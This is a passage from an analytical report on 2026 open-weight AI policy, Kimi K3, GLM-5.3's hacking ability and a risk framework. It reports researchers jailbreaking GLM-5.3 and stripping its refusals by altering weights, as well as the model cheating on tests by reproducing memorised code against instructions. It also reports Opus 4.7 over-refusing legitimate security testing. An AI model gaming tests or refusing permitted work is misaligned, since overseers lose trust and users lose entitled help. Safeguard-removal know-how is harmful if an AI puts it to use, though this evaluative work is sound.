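Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken a more limited approach. ITHome reports that in November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly or used widely internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model about its development and use before retiring it, and records the answers. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it continued to offer the model to paying users.

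*Save GPT-4o* cites this promise as a precedent, though Anthropic has not published the weights. Users cannot talk to a stored model, and outsiders cannot study it or confirm that the files are intact. Continued access, as with Opus 3, does more for users, but the company can end it. Storage keeps open the options of bringing the model back, letting researchers examine it, or publishing it once the risks are better understood, all of which become impossible once the last copy is gone. It also avoids the main danger of release, because the developer can still decide who runs the model and with what safeguards.

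The coalition asks OpenAI for roughly this much as a fallback. It would cost the company little, and OpenAI could agree without accepting the campaigners' view of GPT-4o or conceding anything to the plaintiffs. OpenAI may have to keep the weights for now, since parties to American lawsuits generally have to preserve relevant evidence, but that obligation would not outlast the litigation.

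## Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter: why companies argue for openness

In July 2026, while a coalition of users was asking OpenAI for GPT-4o's weights, much of the American AI industry was publicly praising open weights, and OpenAI soon joined in. Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled in the middle of the month, prompted the praise. It came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Officials in Washington discussed how to discourage American companies from using the model. On 24 July, three days before the weights came out, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter defending open-weight models.

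### What Moonshot published

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like Grok-1, but about nine times as large. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which the model uses 104 billion for any one token. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot had already compressed the model. Even so, holding it would take twenty GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which means three eight-GPU servers instead of the one that can hold Grok 2.5.

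*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot also published a technical report and three pieces of its training software. Lv does not list the training data among the releases, so K3 appears to be open-weight but not fully open, although Moonshot calls it open-source.

The K3 licence is stricter than the one for Kimi K2, which only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. A business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3, according to 0dev's *Moonshot AI Releases Open Weights for 2.8 Trillion Parameter Kimi-K3 Model*. A university could still run K3 on its own servers without asking Moonshot.

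That clause suggests one reason for giving the model away. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away, and Moonshot could negotiate with the largest of those companies. Publishing the weights also attracts developers. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of cheap, downloadable models helps Chinese companies improve them, which spreads them further. None of these reasons has much to do with letting outsiders inspect the model.

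### The alarm in Washington

American officials had two complaints about K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had trained it on the output of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation, using Nvidia chips that the US does not allow to be exported to China. AI companies routinely distill their own models. The second complaint was about security. CEPA, a think tank, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found it easy to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards of Chinese open models.

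Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the first complaint is about fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, not about open weights. That seems right, since the alleged theft would have been the same if Moonshot had kept K3 closed. But publishing the weights limits what the government can do about it, because sanctions on Moonshot would not remove copies of K3 from anyone's servers.

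Officials considered several measures short of a ban, including cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases. They had also looked at putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that face trade restrictions. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) claims this would effectively block American access to their technology. That seems doubtful, because Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already on the list and its weights were still free to download.

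### The letter's case for safety

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter, which doesn't mention China or K3. Much of the letter is about the economy. The signatories argue that open weights let small firms and public institutions use advanced AI cheaply, lower prices through competition, and keep customers from being locked into one provider.

Their argument about safety starts with a concession. They accept that a developer loses control of weights it has published, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They then give four reasons for thinking that a ban would be the wrong response:

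- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses.
- Closed models can fail too, and outsiders may be unable to detect it when they do.
- If everyone depends on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure.
- Many researchers and developers can examine an open model, find its flaws and build safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software.

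The second reason is sound, and outside research on DeepSeek-R1 supports part of the fourth. Outsiders used R1's weights to show that its censorship was in the model itself, and CrowdStrike used them to look for politically triggered flaws in the code it writes. The signatories could have cited this work, but the letter contains no examples.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker, since nobody can read and repair weights the way programmers read and repair code. The signatories describe vulnerabilities being "discovered and remediated across many teams", but the evidence from R1 is mostly about discovering them.

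The first reason shows only that defenders need capable models. A developer could meet that need without releasing the weights publicly, by giving verified security teams special access to a closed model. The signatories could reply that such schemes tend to favour large, well-connected organisations, and that a small hospital's IT department might wait a long time for approval. How much open weights would help that department depends on whether it has the staff and money to use them.

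The letter asks the government for support such as computing power for researchers and shared datasets, and urges it not to treat all distillation as theft. It does not commit any signatory to publish a model, disclose its training data or pay for outside testing.

### Who signed

The letter had 25 signatories on its first day, according to *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show* (Park, 2026). They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them.

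Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend (Quartz, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft counted more than 270 the next day. By then, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had also signed. Anthropic did not sign.

### What the signatories stood to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, whoever made the model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that Nvidia gains when open models lead more companies to run AI on its hardware, while a company that charges for access to its own model may lose customers. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers, so they can also earn money from customers who download a free model and need somewhere to run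 it.

Other signatories build products on models they did not train, and want those models to be cheap. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a congressional report discussed in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, signed the letter and uses several Chinese models. Replit, which sells a programming tool, also signed, and its president told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. Nearly 200 start-ups made a similar case in their own letter. CEPA quotes one founder, Suhail Doshi, who predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die" if the government banned the Chinese models.

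A free model can also hurt a rival. A company that earns its money from chips, advertising or cloud computing can give away a model that OpenAI or Anthropic would have to charge for, and so force their prices down. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026) relays the view that open models cut the profits of closed developers without reducing how much AI people use.

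European law supplies another motive, though a limited one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It waives this for a model with public weights and a free and open-source licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The waiver disappears if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

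$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. With 104 billion active weights, K3 would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, which is an ordinary amount of text for a leading model. Its licence might disqualify it anyway, since some companies need a separate agreement. The exemption therefore gives developers of smaller models a reason to publish, and does little for those at the frontier.

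### Why an interest does not refute an argument

The letter is lobbying, but Nvidia's profits have no bearing on whether defenders need capable models or whether outsiders can find flaws in K3. People can check both claims without trusting Nvidia. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested that Anthropic was using safety concerns to protect its closed models from competition. Even if he were right about the motive, open weights could still be dangerous.

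A company's interest in openness is a good reason to look for what its argument leaves out. The open-weights letter doesn't explain how rarely anyone can repair copies already in use, and its writers had no incentive to. The interest matters more when readers have to take a company's word for something, such as the results of unpublished tests. It also helps predict what a company will do later, because a firm that publishes weights for commercial reasons may stop when those reasons change.

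In a July 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because more people could scrutinise them. He also explained that publishing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue, because its business did not depend on selling access to them. Less than two years later, in April 2026, Meta launched its new model, Muse Spark, as a closed model. It still signed the open-weights letter in July, then published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August and promised to release more.

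It is unclear whether Meta has kept that promise. In November, a Reuters article carried by NDTV as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* still gave Muse Glimmer as its example of an open-weight model from Meta, but it did not claim to list them all. In any case, the argument that scrutiny makes models safer applied to Muse Spark as much as to Llama. If Meta had published Llama mainly for scrutiny, it should have explained why Muse Spark needed less of it.

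### Amodei and Ball

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to his critics on 27 July. He wrote that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports, and that those without dangerous capabilities "are a public good". He also did not think a ban on American companies using Chinese models would help, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect companies like his own from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

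In the post Anthropic published, he asked instead for three things: keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation, and "requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly over whether defenders gain as much from a capable model as attackers do. The signatories discuss cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a vulnerability and fix it the same day. Amodei discusses biology, where he worries that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers far more than defenders. Amodei does not claim to know that this will happen, and wants tests before release to settle the question.

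This is a better answer than a ban or a blanket permission because it depends on what a particular model can do. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) similarly proposes that a model should have to pass safety tests before companies could sell it in the US. But Amodei's own objection to a ban applies here too. If Moonshot published a model that failed the tests, law-abiding American companies would avoid it and criminals would download it. Defenders would learn about the model's dangers from the tests, but attackers could still get it, which is presumably why he emphasizes chips so much.

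His policy on distillation may also hinder scrutiny. In October Anthropic said that its new defences let outsiders extract 90 to 99% less of its models' reasoning. Zhou reports that the company acknowledged some disruption to legitimate users. These may include researchers, since studies like the one by Qiu and colleagues depend on seeing a model's reasoning.

Dean Ball objected to open weights more fundamentally. He had drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In posts on X soon after K3 appeared, he praised the model but called open weights ultimately "ungovernable" and "inherently decelerationist", according to The AI Daily Brief. He called them decelerationist because he thought they discourage investment. If a nearly equivalent free model appears a few months after each expensive one, private companies may not recover what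 they spent, and only the state would still pay for development. He called this outcome "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape".

The first half of this reasoning is plausible, since cheap copies reduce what a closed developer can charge, but the second half is a long extrapolation. Nvidia's investment in Reflection AI shows that at least some private investors fund open models because they profit elsewhere.

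Ball also wrote about what the government might do. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), he predicted that the administration would eventually settle on creating regulatory risk around Chinese models, so that cautious companies would avoid them without a ban. CEPA and Shopifreaks instead describe this as a recommendation. After heavy criticism, including from administration officials, he posted a clarification, which Shopifreaks calls a retraction. His employer signed the letter about a week after the original posts.

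### What the government had decided by December

The administration's clearest decision favoured open weights. In June President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release, and on 4 August the White House showed AI companies how this would work. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, added that developers would voluntarily submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, and that an open model might face review later if it made a breakthrough.

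This arrangement exempts open models from testing before release, even though such testing matters more for them than for closed models because a developer cannot recall published weights. The White House may have reasoned that American open models were not yet capable enough to need testing, but then a threshold based on capability would have excluded them without a special exemption.

Congress was mostly concerned with Chinese models. In September, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) described a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. On 1 October two representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained a similar ban for the Department of Defense. That ban also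 covered models derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning or distillation, a provision that would be hard to enforce when a supplier does not disclose which model it started from.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, and for support for American alternatives. The committees also warned that Chinese models might behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Uren finds this warning vague, because the same could be true of any AI system, and he thinks the companies in the investigation were taking sensible precautions. DoorDash, for instance, treats a model's output as untrusted and uses a digital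 fingerprint to check that the downloaded files match those the developer published, although this does not show that the model is safe.

Few of these proposals had become binding by early December. Reuters reported in November that officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and that the US had not restricted those models or punished their developers. The government had itself used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations on an official website. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the final defence bill, which Congress had not yet released, would probably include tighter limits on chip exports to China. Americans could still download K3 and publish their own weights.

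### Who "the community" is

The signatories write that open weights allow "a broad community of researchers and developers" to examine models. The phrase covers people with different aims. Goodfire, which signed, needs the weights because it studies the inside of models. A start-up that builds a customer-service tool on K3 wants low prices and may never look inside it. A cloud company wants both as customers. All three oppose a ban, which is enough for a joint letter, but they would disagree over a proposal that developers publish their training data or pay for independent tests.

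Few of the letter's signatories are people who use AI without building it. The August list includes no university or trade union, and no group that obviously speaks for consumers. OpenAI signed, and so endorsed the argument that customers should not depend on a single provider. It did not reply to the GPT-4o campaigners when they made much the same argument.

Others have no say because they never chose a model. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer support, and a guest who contacts the company about a booking has no part in that choice. Writers whose work is in the training data have no say either, nor do people who appear in fake sexual images made with an open image model.

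## GLM-5.3: cyber capability in a model anyone can modify

On 14 August 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Three weeks earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies had published their letter defending open weights. Its main safety argument, which GLM-5.3 put to the test, was that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.

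Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to give an attacker something useful, such as control of the computer. Many flaws never lead to an exploit, and writing a good one has usually taken a skilled person days or weeks.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened the model to customers through its own services, and published the weights last, on 25 August. That was 11 days after the announcement and three days earlier than planned. Z.ai had published the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June without any such delay.

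Reports disagree about the model's size and licence, partly because Z.ai published two models. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion weights for the main model. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has about 321 billion and uses the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The main model has its own licence. An article by the Italian technology company noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, describes it as nearly identical to MIT, except that companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but it doesn't stop an attacker from running the model on a rented server.

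According to the model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. Z.ai calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. So Z.ai intended the model to gain this skill, though it may well have underestimated how much the training would improve it.

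Safety tests of GLM-5.2 as published could not show how dangerous a well-funded team might make it. Anyone could download the model from June, and within two months Z.ai had more than doubled its score on a test of exploit writing by training the same base further, though few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured the gap in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest would normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

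AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and they contain no defenders who might notice the attack.

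AISI measures the gap by release dates, which may make Chinese developers look closer than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often wait months. If so, the American companies' unreleased models are further ahead than AISI's figure suggests. But AISI wanted to know how long defenders have to prepare after a capability first appears in a closed model and before it appears in one that anybody can download. Release dates are the right measure of that, provided the defenders can use the closed model.

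CAISI, the American government centre that had evaluated DeepSeek, reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It also placed GLM-5.2's cyber capability near that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked an agent built on it, although attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model worked better. Weak resistance to hijacking is therefore not inevitable in Chinese open-weight models.

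In late July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a few days before its weights were due for release. K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once given a way in. But in a separate test of 41 flaws, it produced no complete exploits, while the strongest models averaged 20.

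### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

That separate test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known and already fixed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

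| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Public | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Public | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Public | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 78.0% |

The K3 score comes from the joint test, and those for GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 come from Z.ai's model card. CAISI measured the other four. Small differences mean little because the testers used different software and settings. (GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint test.)

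The table makes Z.ai's claim look plausible but does not confirm it, because Z.ai ran the tests itself. Others soon tested GLM-5.3 too. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

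The most alarming assessment of GLM-5.3 is Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September. It compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. In 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on a second, internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at all of them. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are too small to rank them.

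The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws nobody had reported. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes one session in which the model found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller Flash model built a working exploit from two known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

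Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments think free Chinese models are dangerous. Tom's Hardware noted that the company was also considering a stock market listing. But Anthropic's findings about capability fit CAISI's. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August, so if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, it is about four months behind. Calling it "Mythos-class" sounds more dramatic but describes roughly the same result. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models than Mythos Preview.

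Irregular, an independent security company, found a larger gap in October. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

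Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 cheating in separate tests, where it repeatedly got the right answer by reproducing code from memory after being told not to. Z.ai had restricted internet access during its own cyber tests to prevent cheating, but that can't stop a model from reproducing memorised answers. Some of GLM-5.3's benchmark scores may overstate what it could do with an unfamiliar program. The previously unknown flaws that Anthropic's researchers found are better evidence in this respect because the model cannot have memorised them.

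### Refusals, and what it costs to remove them

Outside tests of GLM-5.2's refusals gave different results, probably because the tasks were worded differently. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the model refused none of its offensive cyber tasks or sensitive biology tasks, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when testers used well-known tricks. Those requests openly stated a harmful purpose. CAISI also gave the model ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no harmful purpose, and it refused none of them.

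Some of those tasks are reasonable for a model to accept, since security staff write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. A legitimate tester at a small company might have the same trouble.

Z.ai said at the launch that it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service. Of these protections, people who download the model get only the refusal training, because the others aren't in the weights.

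Fasano and colleagues got past those refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. As in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, the comparison favours the closed models because they have filters on their developer's servers, but it reflects what an attacker would face.

The researchers then altered the weights to remove the model's refusals. They had no previous experience with the method and spent about $4,400 on computing, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, a Turkish account of the report. It says the refusal rate fell from over 90% to 3%, while Tom's Hardware gives 6% for the main model and 14% for Flash. The altered model could still do most of its normal work. Other people had already shared versions without refusals online, so an attacker might not have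 to spend the $4,400.

Irregular reported no refusals from the published model during its attack simulations. Removing the model's refusals may therefore make little difference to anyone who phrases a request as a technical task.

### What the release added

The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 depends on what attackers could already do before 25 August. They could download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and some had misused closed models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that skilled people could also find many of the same flaws without a leading model. A capable government hacking team probably gained little from GLM-5.3.

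The release added the most capability in exploit writing. K3 had written no complete exploits in the joint test, and GLM-5.2 had failed every task on Anthropic's internal benchmark. GLM-5.3 succeeded in about one in eight attempts on ExploitBench. Even that low success rate can be useful to an attacker, who can run the model many times and needs only one working exploit.

ExploitBench uses flaws that developers have already fixed, but attackers can still exploit such flaws at the many organisations that take weeks to install an update. The published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If a model can turn that patch into an exploit overnight for about $20, these organisations have less time to install it, and a hospital with one overworked technician is in more danger than Google.

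Defenders also benefit, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Security teams can run GLM-5.3 on their own computers and search private code without sending it to anyone. WIRED's article *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Z.ai argued for the release on the grounds that advanced tools should be available to small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software, and not be controlled by a few closed-model companies.

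Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. It rated 1,097 of them medium or high in severity, and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). If the count is accurate, the benefit will be substantial once developers repair the flaws. The count calls for caution, however, because the researchers behind CyberGym, another benchmark in Z.ai's announcement, confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities when they checked 759 crashes by hand, according to an earlier noze article, *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai may have filtered its list much more carefully, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the individual flaws.

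Z.ai also found these flaws before it published the weights, so the findings do not show that defenders needed a public release. Anthropic, which also has an interest in how its model is seen, reports that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview while its weights stayed private. Publication is needed only to help people whom neither company would have invited to use its model privately.

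The cost of hardware excludes some attackers. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 750 gigabytes, so it needs a server with eight large GPUs. A teenager with a gaming computer cannot run it, but a criminal group could rent such a server. Within days, people had also published compressed versions that need less memory. Flash is less than half the size of the main model, and noze counted 441,348 downloads of it by 2 September, compared with 94,403 of the main model.

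Anthropic calculated the exploit's $20.40 cost from the rates for Z.ai's own service, where the company can watch requests and block accounts, so it is not the price of a private attack. An attacker who wants secrecy has to pay for a server or find a careless hosting company. The main model is therefore most useful to attackers who have some money but lack the expertise to write exploits themselves. That probably describes many ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment.

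In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models in cybersecurity to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Defenders who could use Mythos Preview had a lead of about four months, but other defenders first got a model of that strength at about the same time as attackers. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 therefore looks real but temporary, and it falls mainly on organisations that are slow to update their software.

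### Evidence of real misuse

There is little public evidence of attacks with open-weight language models. The most serious case is an attack on Taiwan's government in which Dream, a security company, found open-source AI agents in use, according to Axios. But an open-source agent is the software that directs a model, and it can work with a closed model, so the finding does not by itself prove that the attackers had downloaded a model's weights.

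In *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, June 2026), experts thought criminals could use GLM-5.2 privately, but said the AI-written exploits they had seen in real attacks were still poor. GLM-5.3 came out two months later. There is much stronger evidence of people misusing open image models to make fake sexual images.

The best-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve a closed model. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two Anthropic reports, about an extortion scheme and a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude to do much of the work. Anthropic could describe these operations because it had the logs. If the attackers had run GLM-5.2 on their own server, no developer would have seen their activity, and investigators would have had to infer which model they had used from whatever they left behind.

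The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that open models are safe, and no evidence that criminals are using them widely. Saxe, a security researcher, argues that most criminal groups are not held back by any single task, and that a private agent could help them with many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to spreading through it. His forecast is plausible and based on how such groups work, but he has no count of attacks to support it.

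### Easier to test, harder to stop

CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, because it could download the weights from Hugging Face and run them on its own servers. To measure the full ability of the American models, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which only their developers could provide. When two institutes jointly tested K3, Moonshot had not yet released the weights. K3's hosting setup limited them to a selection of their cyber tests, which made their estimate of its overall ability less certain.

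The GLM-5.3 weights also let outsiders run tests that Z.ai's model card does not include. The card gives detailed cyber scores but no refusal rates and no measurements of the model after modification. Anthropic supplied both within five weeks. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic can repeat its tests on GLM-5.3, but not those on Mythos Preview, which remains closed.

This scrutiny came too late to affect the release. CAISI published its assessment 23 days after the weights became public, and Z.ai could no longer change the copies people had already downloaded. The vetted partners who tried GLM-5.3 in August were the only outsiders whose findings could have changed what Z.ai published.

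Z.ai did not immediately respond when journalists asked about Irregular's results.

### The framework Z.ai helped to write

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, praised the August delay as the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for holding back weights. In November, Concordia and Z.ai published guidelines for releases like GLM-5.3's. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because published weights lack the server safeguards that can reduce some of the risk.

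They ask a developer to consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after a skilled team has modified it, and how well society could cope with the harm. The third is the most demanding. They call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release and want auditors to have full access to the weights. They also recommend measuring the marginal risk and filtering the training data.

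The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for approved users.
- Red: the model has crossed a limit for severe harm, such as one for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release.

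Tse and colleagues tell developers to periodically review the cumulative risk of successive releases, which critics of gpt-oss had worried about. If a released model later turns out to belong in the red zone, they expect other organisations to help limit the damage.

The framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, saying that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The source for this is a statement Z.ai posted on 14 August, 11 days before the weights came out, so it can show only what Z.ai planned. The framework does not include the evaluation results, assign GLM-5.3 to a zone, or say whether Z.ai ran the worst-case test that the framework calls necessary. Those details would have let readers see how the rules work on a hard case.

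The framework is a set of non-binding recommendations. It leaves each developer to judge its own model and sets no penalty for ignoring the result. It also mentions duties that EU law, not the framework, imposes on some developers. Z.ai does not promise in the document to apply the framework to its next model.

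## OLMo 3, Apertus and K2 Horizon: publishing the training data as well

Anyone can use GLM-5.3's weights to measure its hacking ability, but finding out where that ability came from requires the training data, which Z.ai kept private. Some developers publish their data, or at least the means to rebuild it. Three fully open releases from 2025 and 2026 are OLMo 3, from a non-profit institute; Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions; and K2 Horizon, from a university in Abu Dhabi.

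### What each developer published

Ai2, a Seattle research institute founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, released OLMo 3 in November 2025. The release included models with 7 and 32 billion weights, the training data, the code and checkpoints from every stage. Ai2 wanted other researchers to be able to change the model at any stage of its development, as well as fine-tune the finished version. Allen's money has paid for much of Ai2's work, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million for its open models.

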